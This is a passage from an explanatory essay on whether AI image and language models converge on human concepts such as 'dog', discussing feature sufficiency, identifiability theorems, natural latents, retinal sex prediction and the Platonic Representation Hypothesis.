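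Giving every model the same number of features, and so the same number of weights to adjust, didn't help. The mistakes also went beyond mix-ups between near-identical models. In an expanded set of 30 models, the winner had the right type of training (on labels, on images alone or on images with captions) only 73.7% of the time. The fitting itself seems to be a large part of the problem. It pulls very different models towards the same human pattern of similarities, and models that it changed a lot were harder to identify afterwards.

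Less flexible fitting made the right model easier to identify, but predicted people's choices less well. Avitan and Golan's exact percentages depend on the models they chose and the single task they used. Real experiments are also harder in one respect, because none of the candidate models is a human brain. A high fitted score is good evidence that a simple reweighting can extract human-like similarities from a network, but much weaker evidence that the network represents things that way when performing its own task.

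### What the state is about

Some philosophers would deny that even a perfect match shows that two systems share a representation. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply an old problem from Jerry Fodor to claims that AI models are converging on the same representations. Suppose a state inside a system becomes active whenever a dog is present, but a horse in poor light also activates it. The state might represent dogs, making its response to the horse an error, or it might represent "dog, or horse in poor light", making that response correct. Two systems could respond identically to dogs and horses, and their dissimilarity matrices would be the same on either interpretation.

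One reply is that a state's function settles what it represents. On a view associated with the philosopher Ruth Millikan, if a state evolved because it helped animals deal with dogs, it represents dogs, and it is a mistake when a horse triggers it. AI systems didn't evolve, but Nicholas Shea argues that learning from feedback can also give a state a function. If he is right, a trained classifier could have states that represent things.

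On Shea's view, what a network represents depends partly on its training. Suppose one network learns from the names people give to photographs and another learns from pedigree records. The two could have identical patterns of similarity and still represent different things, because success in training meant predicting names for the first and ancestry for the second.

A researcher who wants to know whether a classifier relies on the dog's ears or the lawn can set the objection aside, because that question is about which features affect the output. The objection is harder to ignore when the concern is the one that opens the essay, that a system's goal might stop corresponding to anything in its model of the world. If the goal is to protect dogs, it matters whether the system's internal state represents dogs or whatever people would call a dog in a photograph.

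In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever argue that AI systems could have contents that match none of ours, and that we might not know what a system's category means even if we knew everything it applies to. This does not worry them much in practice, because people could still look for a human concept that is close enough. If a system's category differed from the human category of dogs only over wolf-dog hybrids and convincing robot dogs, "dog" would be a usable translation for most purposes.

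## Whether the best predictor must use human features

A classifier with unlimited photographs and unlimited capacity still has only the photograph to go on. The best it can do is give the probability that the thing pictured is a dog, taking every pixel into account. This is the limit predictor. For a photograph x, it is

p*(x) = P(dog | x)

Even this predictor is sometimes uncertain. If a real dog and a good robot dog could produce exactly the same picture, the predictor can't determine from the picture which one it shows, however much extra data it has.

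Step 3 of the argument in *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* is a claim about this predictor: no features predict membership better than the ones people use. Write H(x) for what those human features are like in a given photograph, meaning its outline, ears, coat and so on. If nothing predicts better, then someone who knew only H(x) could give the same probability as someone who had the whole photograph:

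P(dog | x) = P(dog | H(x)) for every photograph x that can occur

"No better predictor" establishes only sufficiency, which means that other features add nothing to the human ones. Getting from step 3 to step 4 also requires uniqueness, which means that no other set of features does as well.

The essay lists underdetermination as a general pressure towards alien concepts, but doesn't return to it in its argument that dogs are an exception.

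### Three cues for one label

Suppose half the photographs in a collection show dogs, and a system can use three yes-or-no cues: the outline, the fur texture and a faint pixel statistic that people can't see. Each cue matches the label 95% of the time. The cues are independent given the label, so when the outline is misleading, the fur is no more likely than usual to be misleading.

A system that uses only the outline is right 95% of the time, and adding the fur texture doesn't improve that score. When the two cues match, they are almost always right, but they conflict in 9.5% of photographs, where the system can only guess. The pixel statistic helps in exactly those cases.

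| Outline and fur texture | Share of photographs | Accuracy without the pixel statistic | Accuracy with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both correct | 90.25% | 100% | 100% |
| In conflict | 9.5% | 50% | 95% |
| Both wrong | 0.25% | 0% | 0% |
| All photographs | 100% | 95% | about 99.3% |

With all three cues, the system goes with the majority. The limit predictor therefore uses the invisible cue, and sufficiency fails.

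Fur texture leaves the two-cue system's score unchanged, but it helps separate certain predictions from uncertain ones. A cue that indicates a dog multiplies the odds of a dog by 19, because each cue is right 95 times for every 5 times it is wrong. If outline and fur both indicate a dog, the odds are 361 to 1, and if they conflict, the odds are even. The definition of sufficiency above compares probabilities rather than scores to capture this difference.

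In the example, the pixel statistic would add nothing if the outline always matched the label. It would also add nothing if it were just a noisy copy of the fur cue, because the fur cue would already contain all its information about dogs. A hidden cue improves the limit predictor only if it carries information about the label that the visible cues lack.

Now suppose that the outline and the pixel statistic both always match the label. Sufficiency still holds because no feature can predict the label better than the outline does. But a system that uses only the pixel statistic also predicts the label perfectly, so uniqueness fails and the prediction task gives no reason to prefer either feature.

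Researchers who look for sets of genes that predict a disease have run into the same problem, which *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity* states formally. A Markov boundary is a set of variables that makes all the others redundant for predicting the outcome, and that stops doing so if you remove any member. The second condition matters because the full grid of pixels always meets the first, so meeting the first alone doesn't show which features a system needs.

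A prediction problem can have several Markov boundaries. The intersection property guarantees that there is only one, and it holds whenever every combination of values has some chance of occurring. In the 95% version of the example, every combination occurs, so there is only one boundary, and it contains the pixel statistic. When the outline and the statistic are both perfect, a dog's outline never appears with a "not a dog" value of the statistic, and each is a boundary by itself.

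The essay's argument requires that the visible cues contain all the information useful for prediction, and that no hidden cue predicts equally well. Noise in the cues helps meet the second requirement by removing exact ties, but it undermines the first because hidden cues can then add information.

*Extending greedy feature selection algorithms to multiple solutions* calls this kind of tie information equivalence, which means that once you know either set of features, the other adds no information about the outcome. Height in centimetres and height in inches are a trivial example. I expect ties, or near-ties, to be common among the features of a photograph, because a system computes all of them from the same pixels.

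If the task is to predict what people would call the thing in a photograph, the features people use should be nearly sufficient, but other features might work as well. For example, a pixel pattern that accompanies every dog-like outline in the data would also predict people's answers.

### How much the answers determine the representation

All limit predictors must produce the same probability p*(x) when given the same photograph x, for any photograph that can occur. Several research groups have tried to work out how similar two networks must be internally if they give the same answers.

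Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a result that is encouraging for convergence. It covers networks of a common form, including many image classifiers. Such a network turns a photograph x into a list of M numbers, f(x), which is its last representation before the answer. It also has a list of M numbers, g(y), for each label y. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and gives each label a probability proportional to the exponential of the total:

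P(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "dog" and "wolf" is f(x) · (g(dog) − g(wolf)). If two networks always give the same probabilities, their ratios also match, so each pair of labels gives one equation connecting the two networks' representations. With M independent equations, you can solve for all M numbers in one network's representation in terms of the other's. The two representations are therefore the same up to a linear transformation, meaning that each number in one is a weighted sum of the numbers in the other.

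A linear transformation can stretch and skew distances, so these networks could still get different scores in a comparison of similarity patterns. But a researcher can use weighted sums to read the same information from either representation.

However, a classifier needs at least M + 1 labels to provide M independent equations. A system that only separates dogs from non-dogs provides one equation, so its answers determine its representation only if that representation is a single number. The result therefore gives almost no support to the essay's example.

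Classifiers with more labels do better, but some still have too few for the theorem. In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) used two networks trained on ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 labels. That is too few for the ResNet-50, whose last representation has 2,048 numbers, but enough for the vision transformer, whose last representation has 768. Language models usually meet the requirement easily, since they choose among tens of thousands of possible next words or word fragments.

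The theorem also assumes that the two networks' probabilities are exactly equal. Separately trained networks almost never satisfy this, even with the same data, and close probabilities are not enough. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that two networks' probabilities can be as close as you like, by the usual measure, while no linear transformation makes their representations match.

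The usual measure, the KL divergence, weights disagreement about each label by the label's probability. Suppose one network places its cluster of dog photographs between the cats and the wolves, while another places it between the trucks and the ships. Given a clear photograph of a dog, both assign almost all the probability to the label "dog". The arrangement of the clusters affects only how each network divides the tiny remainder among wrong labels, so it barely changes the KL divergence. In one simulation of this kind, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the networks became more confident, while the correlation between their representations never rose above about 0.001.

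Nielsen and her co-authors found something similar in trained networks. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and forced each network to represent every picture with two numbers. One network placed trucks between cars and ships, while another placed them between cars and horses. The two networks classified new pictures about equally well, but the correlation between their representations was only 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect linear match.

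This pair shows that similar scores don't guarantee similar representations. However, the KL divergence between the two networks was above 1, so their answers were not nearly the same. Two numbers are also very few for representing ten categories, whereas a network with hundreds could place dogs near cats, wolves and horses at once. In a separate experiment with artificial data, wider networks gave answers closer to each other's and had more similar representations, which is some evidence that the problem shrinks with network size.

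A stricter measure of closeness does guarantee similar representations. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) compares the networks' raw scores for each label, before they are converted into probabilities. If these scores are close enough, the networks' last representations must be close to a linear match. But ordinary training reduces the KL divergence, which only weakly limits how far apart the raw scores can be. The paper's bound multiplies the divergence by a factor that grows as the smallest probability shrinks. With 1,000 labels, the smallest probability can't be above 0.001, so the factor is at least about 190,000 by the paper's formula.

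The same researchers also trained one network to copy another. A copy trained to match the original's probabilities could lose features that people can name and that were easy to read from the original. Matching the raw scores instead preserved these features much better. So a network can learn to give the same answers as another without keeping that network's human-like features in a readable form.

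### What happens inside the network

All of these results are about a network's last representation. Its detectors for ears and fur are usually in earlier layers, where representations can vary more.

*Not all solutions are created equal*, by Lukas Braun, Erin Grant and Andrew Saxe, explores this freedom in a very simple network. The network multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W₁ to get the hidden representation, then multiplies that by a second matrix W₂ to get the output. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, changes the hidden representation but not the output, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel out.

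Braun and his co-authors used this freedom to make a network's hidden representations of a set of items form the shape of an elephant when plotted. They also changed a more realistic network, which classifies handwritten digits, until its hidden activity for 1,024 training images resembled a picture of two elephants. The network still predicted the same label for each training image as it had before the change.

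A network with elephant-shaped activity need not use alien features. If two networks give the same output for every possible photograph, they must respond to a lawn or an outline in the same way, however they store the information. Rearranging the stored information makes a network harder to interpret but doesn't change which properties of the picture affect its answers. The three-cue example differs because its two systems give the same answers only on photographs where the cues occur together.

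The researchers also created the elephants themselves. Before they altered the digit network, its representation reflected the structure of its task. To explain why trained networks tend to have such representations, the researchers looked for advantages that would favour them. In the simple network, neither good performance on new data nor resistance to noise in the input favoured them, but resistance to noise in the weights did. A network that keeps working when its weights change slightly must have a pattern of similarities that the training data completely determine.

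Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, show that training can pick out one of many equally good solutions. They studied deep linear networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using small random batches of examples. In their model, two networks of different sizes that learn from different data end up with the same representation in every pair of layers, apart from a rotation. Most of the equally good solutions don't have this property. The underlying theorem, from *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), requires layers wide enough for the task and holds for any starting weights.

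This may not tell us much about image classifiers. A deep linear network can only compute weighted sums of pixels, so it couldn't recognise a dog that might appear anywhere in the picture and in any pose. Ziyin and Chuang also identify at least six ways in which the agreement can break down. Furthermore, both results are about networks agreeing with each other, and networks that all used the same faint pixel statistic would agree perfectly even though their concept of a dog was unlike a human one.

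*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) gives conditions under which nonlinear networks must nearly agree even in their internal layers, up to changes such as rotations. The task must fully determine the network's outputs, and the layers after the representation must not stretch or squash differences too much. A dog classifier seems to fit the second condition poorly, because its later layers have to turn very different lists of numbers, for a black poodle and a golden retriever, into the same answer.

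Reizinger and colleagues relate representations to the world instead of to each other. They assume that a limited number of underlying factors, such as an object's size and position, generate each picture, and that different factor values always produce different pictures. They also assume that each category's examples cluster in a particular way around a centre, and that there are enough categories with centres spread far enough apart. Under these assumptions, a linear transformation can recover the factors from the last representation of a classifier that reaches the lowest possible error.

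In simulations with five factors and 100 categories, the recovery explained 99.8% of the variation. This fell to 82.1% with 20 factors, and to 65.5% when the examples in each category were packed more tightly around the centre. Real photographs probably have far more than 20 factors, and nobody has a complete list of them. In ImageNet classifiers, the researchers could test only for properties that human annotators had marked. They predicted most of these well above chance, but acknowledge that such properties are probably not the true factors.

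Even if all the assumptions held, the result would favour the factors that generate pictures, whether or not people can see them. These factors include a camera's faint processing pattern as well as a dog's size. The theorem also would not show which factors the classifier uses to pick the label "dog".

### Telling a person's sex from the back of the eye

Machines can predict at least one well-known category from images using features people don't use. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues reported that a neural network could predict a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Eye doctors had no known way of doing this. According to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, experimental evidence indicates that they can't do it better than chance.

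The network had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.97, which means it would correctly rank the photographs of a randomly chosen man and woman 97% of the time. People sometimes misdescribe this as being right about 97% of individual photographs.

The network might have learned some quirk of its data. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, pointed out that nobody had yet replicated the result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, then trained another model for the task. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* gives its AUC as 0.93 and its accuracy as 86.5%, after training on 175,825 photographs. On photographs from elsewhere, its accuracy fell to 78.6%. That drop suggests that some of what the model learned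 was specific to its original data, but it still did far better than chance.

Researchers have since tried to find out which features these models use. In Korot and colleagues' model, the area around the fovea, which provides the sharpest vision, was important. A different model relied on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. These findings identify only regions, without showing which features in them the models use. According to *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, heat maps of the important areas and other measurements have not yet provided an explanation.

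Another approach starts with features that people can measure. In the work that *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* builds on, researchers combined the paths of blood vessels, the position and shape of the optic disc and the colour around it to predict sex in young adults, with an AUC of about 0.78. They found that women's optic discs were more oval, their retinas had stronger green and blue tones, and one of their retinal arteries ran closer to the fovea.

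People have learned to name some of the differences, as Olah learned new features of dog breeds from ImageNet models. The remaining gap, between 0.78 and at least 0.93, can't be attributed entirely to hidden features, because the studies used different people and very different amounts of data. But the networks found reliable information that trained experts had looked at for years without noticing.

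The case shows that people's features can miss information in an image. It doesn't directly contradict step 3, because the essay's claim is about things that people already classify by looking at them. People judge sex from faces, bodies and voices, and had no reason to learn to judge it from retinas, so there were no human features for the network to match or beat.

### Why dogs might be different

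People are very good at recognising dogs in clear photographs, which leaves little room for improvement. If the visible features give the right answer 99.9% of the time, a hidden cue can raise accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, a small gain for a large change in how the system works. For the retina, the visible features did no better than chance, so there was much more room to improve.

This makes it plausible that human features are nearly sufficient for identifying dogs in good photographs, but it gives no reason to think they are the only features that would work, since other properties in Boyd's cluster might identify dogs just as well.

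A defender of the essay's argument can accept all this and look for a reason other than accuracy to favour human features. One candidate is limited capacity. A system that has to recognise thousands of kinds of thing can use an outline detector for wolves, chairs and teapots as well as dogs, but it can use a pixel statistic peculiar to dogs only for dogs. If capacity is scarce, the outline detector is the better use of it. But this reason gets weaker as systems get more capable, as the essay's author also expects.

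Simplicity could also lead a system to human features, if training favours simple solutions and human features are the simplest ones that work. But what counts as simple depends on the system doing the computing. A person can take in a dog's outline at a glance, while for a network whose early layers process small patches of pixels, a local statistic may be much easier to compute than a shape that extends across the whole picture. Experiments on texture and shape are a better guide here than intuitions about what is simple.

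The argument is strongest when the training data are varied. A pencil drawing of a retriever has an outline but no fur texture, and no pixel statistic that depends on how cameras record fur. Fog, old film and image compression may also destroy that statistic while leaving the outline recognisable. If the training data include enough pictures like these, the outline predicts better than the statistic, since only the outline works in all of them. A demanding reading of "robustly" in step 1 would therefore establish much of what step 3 does not, because a system that recognises dogs in drawings can't be relying on the pixel statistic alone.

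The system could still be relying partly on the pixel statistic. In the earlier case where both cues are perfect, a simple linear model could put a weight of w on the outline and 1 − w on the pixel statistic. If each cue then picks up the same amount of random noise, the expected error from the noise is proportional to w² + (1 − w)², which is smallest when w is one half. If the noise in the pixel statistic has nine times the variance of the noise in the outline, the best weight on the outline rises to 0.9, but the pixel statistic keeps the other 0.1. Noise of this kind makes a system rely less on a fragile cue without making it drop the cue entirely.

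A flexible system can also use different cues in different pictures. It might rely on the outline in drawings and add the pixel statistic in photographs. When the outline already identifies the animal, the statistic doesn't improve the prediction, and a mild preference for simplicity might be enough to remove it. But in a photograph of a distant animal at dusk, the outline could be that of a dog or a fox. Even a weak hidden cue would then improve the prediction, and the preference for simplicity would have to be much stronger to remove it.

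## Whether the world gives every learner the same categories

A system that only has to label photographs gains no accuracy by using a dog's outline instead of a faint pixel pattern that identifies dogs equally well. But most learners have to predict more than a label. The outline can also help them predict what the animal will look like from behind or whether it will chase a ball, while the pixel pattern is probably useless for those tasks. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has developed a much more general version of this idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis.

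The hypothesis starts from Wentworth's view that most details of a thing don't matter far away from it. Somebody across the street from a dog can predict what they will see or hear from a few facts, such as that the animal is a dog, how big it is and which way it is running. The position of each hair makes no difference to them. He thinks a short summary of most things contains nearly all the information about them that is relevant far away, and he calls such a summary a natural abstraction. He expects very different learners to arrive at the same summaries, and many everyday human concepts to be among them.

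The hypothesis supports the essay's argument about dogs only if learners arrive at the same summary, because several equally good summaries would cause the same problem as several equally good sets of features.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) note in *Natural Latents* that a baby can learn a new word from a handful of examples. This would be impossible if every conceivable grouping of things were a candidate for the word's meaning, so babies must have narrowed down the candidates before they hear it. This is good evidence that people divide up the world in similar ways, but it is weaker evidence about machines, because babies and their parents have the same kind of brain.

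### Two conditions on a summary

Wentworth and his co-author David Lorell ask when one learner's concept is guaranteed to translate into another's. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make exactly the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a latent, a variable in the agent's model that nobody observes directly. Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

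She has that guarantee if her latent, Λ, meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once you know Λ, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** you can work out Λ from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions a natural latent. One of their examples is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated regions of the gas. Measuring either region gives the temperature, so temperature is redundant. Once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing more about the positions and speeds of the molecules in one region from those in the other, so temperature also mediates.

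Mediation rules out summaries that omit something the two parts share, and redundancy rules out summaries that include anything else. The complete state of one region of the gas, for example, passes the mediation test because it contains everything about X₁, but it fails the redundancy test because nobody could recover it from the other region.

The central theorem is that a latent mediating between X₁ and X₂ determines every latent that is redundant across them. In Wentworth and Lorell's explanation, Bob's latent mediates, so all the information that X₁ and X₂ share goes through it. Alice's latent is redundant, meaning you can recover it from either variable alone, so it is part of that shared information. Bob's latent must therefore contain Alice's, though it may contain more.

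They also prove the converse. Bob may use any latent that explains the connection between X₁ and X₂, including the complete state of X₁ or of X₂. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's whichever he chooses, it has to be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. So only natural latents have this guarantee, at least for agents that meet the assumptions. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents over the same X₁ and X₂, each latent determines the other.

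### A coin flipped 2,000 times

Few summaries meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure how badly a summary fails them. They use entropy, a measure of remaining uncertainty. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a result you already know has none.

In their worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and regards every probability of heads between 0 and 1 as equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether most were heads or tails. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are X₁ and X₂.

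The coin's bias mediates exactly, since the flips are independent once you know the bias. The majority in the first batch is approximately redundant, because Carol can read it from the first batch, and the second batch will nearly always have the same majority unless the coin is close to fair. With 1,000 flips she can estimate the probability of heads to within about 0.03, so the majority is in doubt only if the true probability is between about 0.47 and 0.53, which is the case for about 6% of the possible coins. The uncertainty for those coins is roughly one bit, so the average over all coins is about 0.06 bits (0.058 by exact calculation).

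The theorem says how much error to expect in translation:

error ≤ mediation error + 2 × redundancy error = 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

Someone who thinks about the coin in terms of its exact bias can therefore work out, with very little uncertainty, whether someone who noted only the majority would have written heads or tails.

The translation doesn't work in the other direction, because the majority doesn't determine the bias. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time and one that lands heads 90% of the time both produce a majority of heads. The majority also fails the mediation test. Even if you know that most flips were heads, a first batch with 900 heads makes about 900 heads in the second batch more likely. The bias comes much closer to being a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell discuss a biased die, for which the first 500 rolls and the last 500 give about the same estimate of the bias.

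The division into two large batches matters because a single roll of a die gives very little evidence about its bias, and because the error bound grows with the number of separate observations. A summary that is a good natural latent over two halves of the data can therefore be a poor one over a thousand small pieces.

### What would have to be true of dogs

Suppose that X₁ is the front half of an animal, X₂ is the back half, and the proposed latent is whether the animal is a dog. Redundancy holds fairly well, since most people could identify a dog from either half. Mediation fails badly, because even if you know that the animal is a dog, a black head still makes black hindquarters more likely, and a dachshund's short front legs make short back legs almost certain. To make the two halves independent, a latent would have to include breed, colour, size, age and much else, and the fact that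 the animal is a dog would be a small part of it.

But the theorem requires only that Alice's latent be redundant for Bob's latent to determine it. If either half of an animal shows whether it is a dog, then any latent that fully explains how the two halves go together must also settle whether it is a dog. This moderately supports the essay's argument, because it suggests that a system with an excellent model of animals could not lose the information that a particular animal is a dog, however strange its concepts became. However, the system might not have a separate category for dogs, and the information could be so spread out that nobody would find it.

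Trees and tables have less redundancy, because a leaf may not show whether it came from a tree or a shrub, and a table leg could belong to a chair.

We can also apply the theorem to dogs by analogy with the biased die. Let X₁ be a hundred unrelated dogs and X₂ another hundred, and let the latent be what dogs are like in general, including their usual range of sizes and muzzle shapes. Either group would give roughly the same estimate of the latent. Once you knew the general pattern, you would learn little about one group by studying the other. This fits well with Boyd's view of natural kinds as clusters of properties with common causes.

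The theorem applies here only after somebody has sorted the dogs from the other animals. It might explain why learners that already group dogs together would agree about what dogs are like, but not why they would group them together. The essay's argument has the same restriction.

The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Separately trained networks do so only approximately. A natural latent also may not exist. An exact one exists only when some quantity can be determined from either part alone and the parts are otherwise unrelated, and everyday things rarely meet both conditions.

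### Whose parts, and whose purposes

Alice and Bob must also agree on what X₁ and X₂ are. In a 2023 review of Wentworth's research programme, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner objected that its definitions depend on how one divides the world into variables. A system that divided a photograph into coarse and fine detail, rather than left and right halves, might find different natural latents in it.

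But the theorem needs only one division that both agents accept, and Wentworth and Lorell usually have in mind parts separated in space or time. For dogs, this seems a modest requirement, because a system probably could not predict much about animals without distinguishing the front of a dog from the back, or this morning from this afternoon.

A more serious difficulty is that learners can have different goals. In *Abstractions are not Natural*, a 2024 forum post, Alfred Harwood argues that the concepts a system uses depend on its goals as well as its surroundings. For example, people who have always lived on a tropical island may have no concept of snow because they never need one.

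Defenders of the hypothesis can accept this example, because it shows only that learners don't all use every natural abstraction. It leaves open whether two learners that both have a concept of snow have the same one. Defenders expect natural abstractions to be well separated, with no second concept of snow that differs only slightly from the first. If that is right, a few examples are enough to show which concept someone means. That separation would also help explain why concepts can survive discoveries. When people looked at wood under a microscope and saw cells, they concluded that trees are made of cells rather than that the things in the forest had never been trees.

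This reply works less well when the full summary is too long to store. A full summary of what matters about a dog would include its temperament, health, training and owner as well as its breed. A learner that can't store all of this has to leave some of it out, and what it can leave out depends on what it is trying to do. A vet and a shepherd might reasonably sort the same dogs differently. Speakers of English, Mandarin and Spanish grouped the same 60 containers differently, which may be a mild case of this.

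More capable systems can store longer summaries, so they should face fewer of these choices. That favours agreement among very capable systems, but not particularly between them and people, whose memories will stay the same size.

### Sharks, dolphins and squid

Sharks, dolphins and the extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs had very different ancestors, but they evolved much the same shape because they all had to swim fast without wasting energy. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a forum post from May 2026, applies the same reasoning to concepts. It predicts that learners will reach similar concepts when they have similar data, pressures and goals, and when few solutions would work.

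This kind of convergence can be real and still depend on something that could have been different. Squid, like sharks, hunt in the open sea, but they have no backbone and their bodies are very different from a shark's.

The author thinks the most widespread pressure toward shared categories is the need to save storage and computation. Describing every atom in an apple would take something like 10²⁵ numbers, but a few, such as its position and momentum, are enough for most purposes. The author therefore expects animal brains, vision models and even video-compression software to treat the world as containing objects. Learners would need more in common to share other concepts. Aliens would probably have arithmetic, and if they were about our size, they might have concepts of containers and obstacles. They would probably acquire the concepts of apples and chairs, and presumably dogs, only by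 studying Earth or learning from human data.

The author uses image classifiers to show how agreement can break down. They label ordinary photographs of apples much as people do, but may label an adversarial image of an apple as a toaster. Their concept of an apple therefore matched the human one only on ordinary pictures. Classifiers that process each picture at several resolutions agree with people much better, which suggests to the author that the human-like concept depends partly on how the classifier is built.

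On this view, most evidence for natural abstractions is weaker than it seems. If two networks of similar design learn similar concepts from similar photographs, either the world or their similar training may have forced those concepts on them. Only comparisons between very different learners can separate the two explanations.

A commenter on the post replied that the relevant pressures are nearly universal, since every learner has to predict well with limited time and memory. If those pressures are enough to make learners converge, the two hypotheses hardly differ. But the classifiers that mistake apples for toasters faced the same pressures, and their concepts still differed from people's. A defender of natural abstractions would have to say that those classifiers were not good enough yet. That may be true, but it turns the hypothesis into a prediction about future systems that evidence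 from present systems can't refute.

### Groups that nobody can see

Other commenters on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* disagreed about whether the world contains objective groups at all. One pointed out that whether things form a tight cluster depends on how you measure them. Colours with similar amounts of red, green and blue, for example, may be far apart when described by hue, saturation and lightness. Clusters would therefore be objective only if one set of measurements were the right one.

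Another commenter answered with a picture, drawing dots at random from two groups and then smoothly distorting the plane until the dots no longer formed visible clusters. A good enough statistical analysis could still recover fairly well which group each dot came from. Natural abstraction research relies on this kind of information, which survives almost any change of measurements.

That is a reasonable answer to the charge that all categories are arbitrary. It also raises the likelihood that the world contains groups people can't see that are as real as dogs.

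Photographs are a plausible example. Cameras leave faint traces of their processing across the whole picture, so either half of a photograph might reveal which model of camera took it. The camera model would then be redundant across the two halves, just as "dog" is redundant across the two halves of an animal. The theorem applies equally to both categories, even though people can't see the camera model, so a system that fully explained how the halves of photographs go together would have to contain both.

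A system could learn an additional category of this sort, such as the type of camera that took a picture, and still represent dogs as people do. The hidden category becomes a problem when it helps to predict the visible one. If most of the dog pictures came from phones and most of the wolf pictures from professional cameras, a classifier could use the traces the cameras leave in the images to tell dogs from wolves.

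### Whether models agree with one another

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's view that the things we see are shadows of a deeper reality.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the main test, which uses 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their accompanying texts. For each picture, the researchers find the ten other pictures closest to it in one layer of a vision model, and for its text, the ten other texts closest to it in one layer of a language model. If the two sets of ten have three items in common, the score is 0.3. The average score over all items is the neighbour overlap for those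 two layers. The researchers calculate it for every such pair of layers and report the highest.

Unrelated models would share just under 1% of their neighbours (about 10 in 1,023). Real models share more, and Huh and colleagues found that the overlap rises as language models get better at language. This is surprising because the language models had learned only from text.

Huh and colleagues also reported convergence on centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA compares the similarities between all pairs of items, so it depends on their whole arrangement, including how far apart they are. Neighbour overlap depends only on which items are closest to each other.

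Gröger and colleagues showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they represent. Two networks that produce unrelated lists of numbers still have a CKA above zero, and it rises as the lists get longer relative to the number of pictures. In the models they tested, the lists had up to eight times as many numbers as there were pictures. Taking the highest score across layers also favors deeper models, because the highest of many chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few.

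To correct for both, the researchers shuffled the texts so that each picture had a random partner, then repeated the whole calculation, including the choice of the best layers. After many shuffles they had a threshold that chance alone would exceed only about 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. With an observed score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.25, for example, the calibrated score is 0.20.

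Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the Procrustes distance, another measure of the whole arrangement, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed close to 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which things are near each other, but not on the overall layout, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

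The Aristotelian version might be enough for models to share the category of dogs. If every capable model represents a retriever as similar to other dogs, it may not matter whether the models agree on how much less similar tables are.

### Arguments over the calibration

Two later papers dispute what these results show. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the comparison changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. Either difference could explain why one trend survived and the other shrank.

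They therefore built a measure that is global but ignores distances. For each model, a minimum spanning tree joins all 1,024 items into a single network with 1,023 links, keeping the total length of the links as small as possible. The measure is the share of links that appear in both models' trees. It was above chance for all 204 pairs of models after calibration, and generally rose with model size. It also ranked the pairs almost exactly as neighbour overlap did, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

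The researchers then weighted each shared neighbour or link by how closely its length matched in the two models. When a 10% difference in length cut the weight to about 0.39, the average score fell to 39% of its original value for neighbours and 35% for tree links. Some fall was inevitable because the weights can only reduce the score. More informatively, the score also rose less with model size as the researchers required closer matches. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which things are related, both locally and globally, and much less on the distances between them.

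Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, doubt that the minimum spanning tree adds much. Such a tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. In the pairs they studied, these links made up about 88% of those the two trees shared, so the supposedly global measure was mostly counting nearest neighbours again. The remaining links matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but the researchers could not establish that the match improved with model size.

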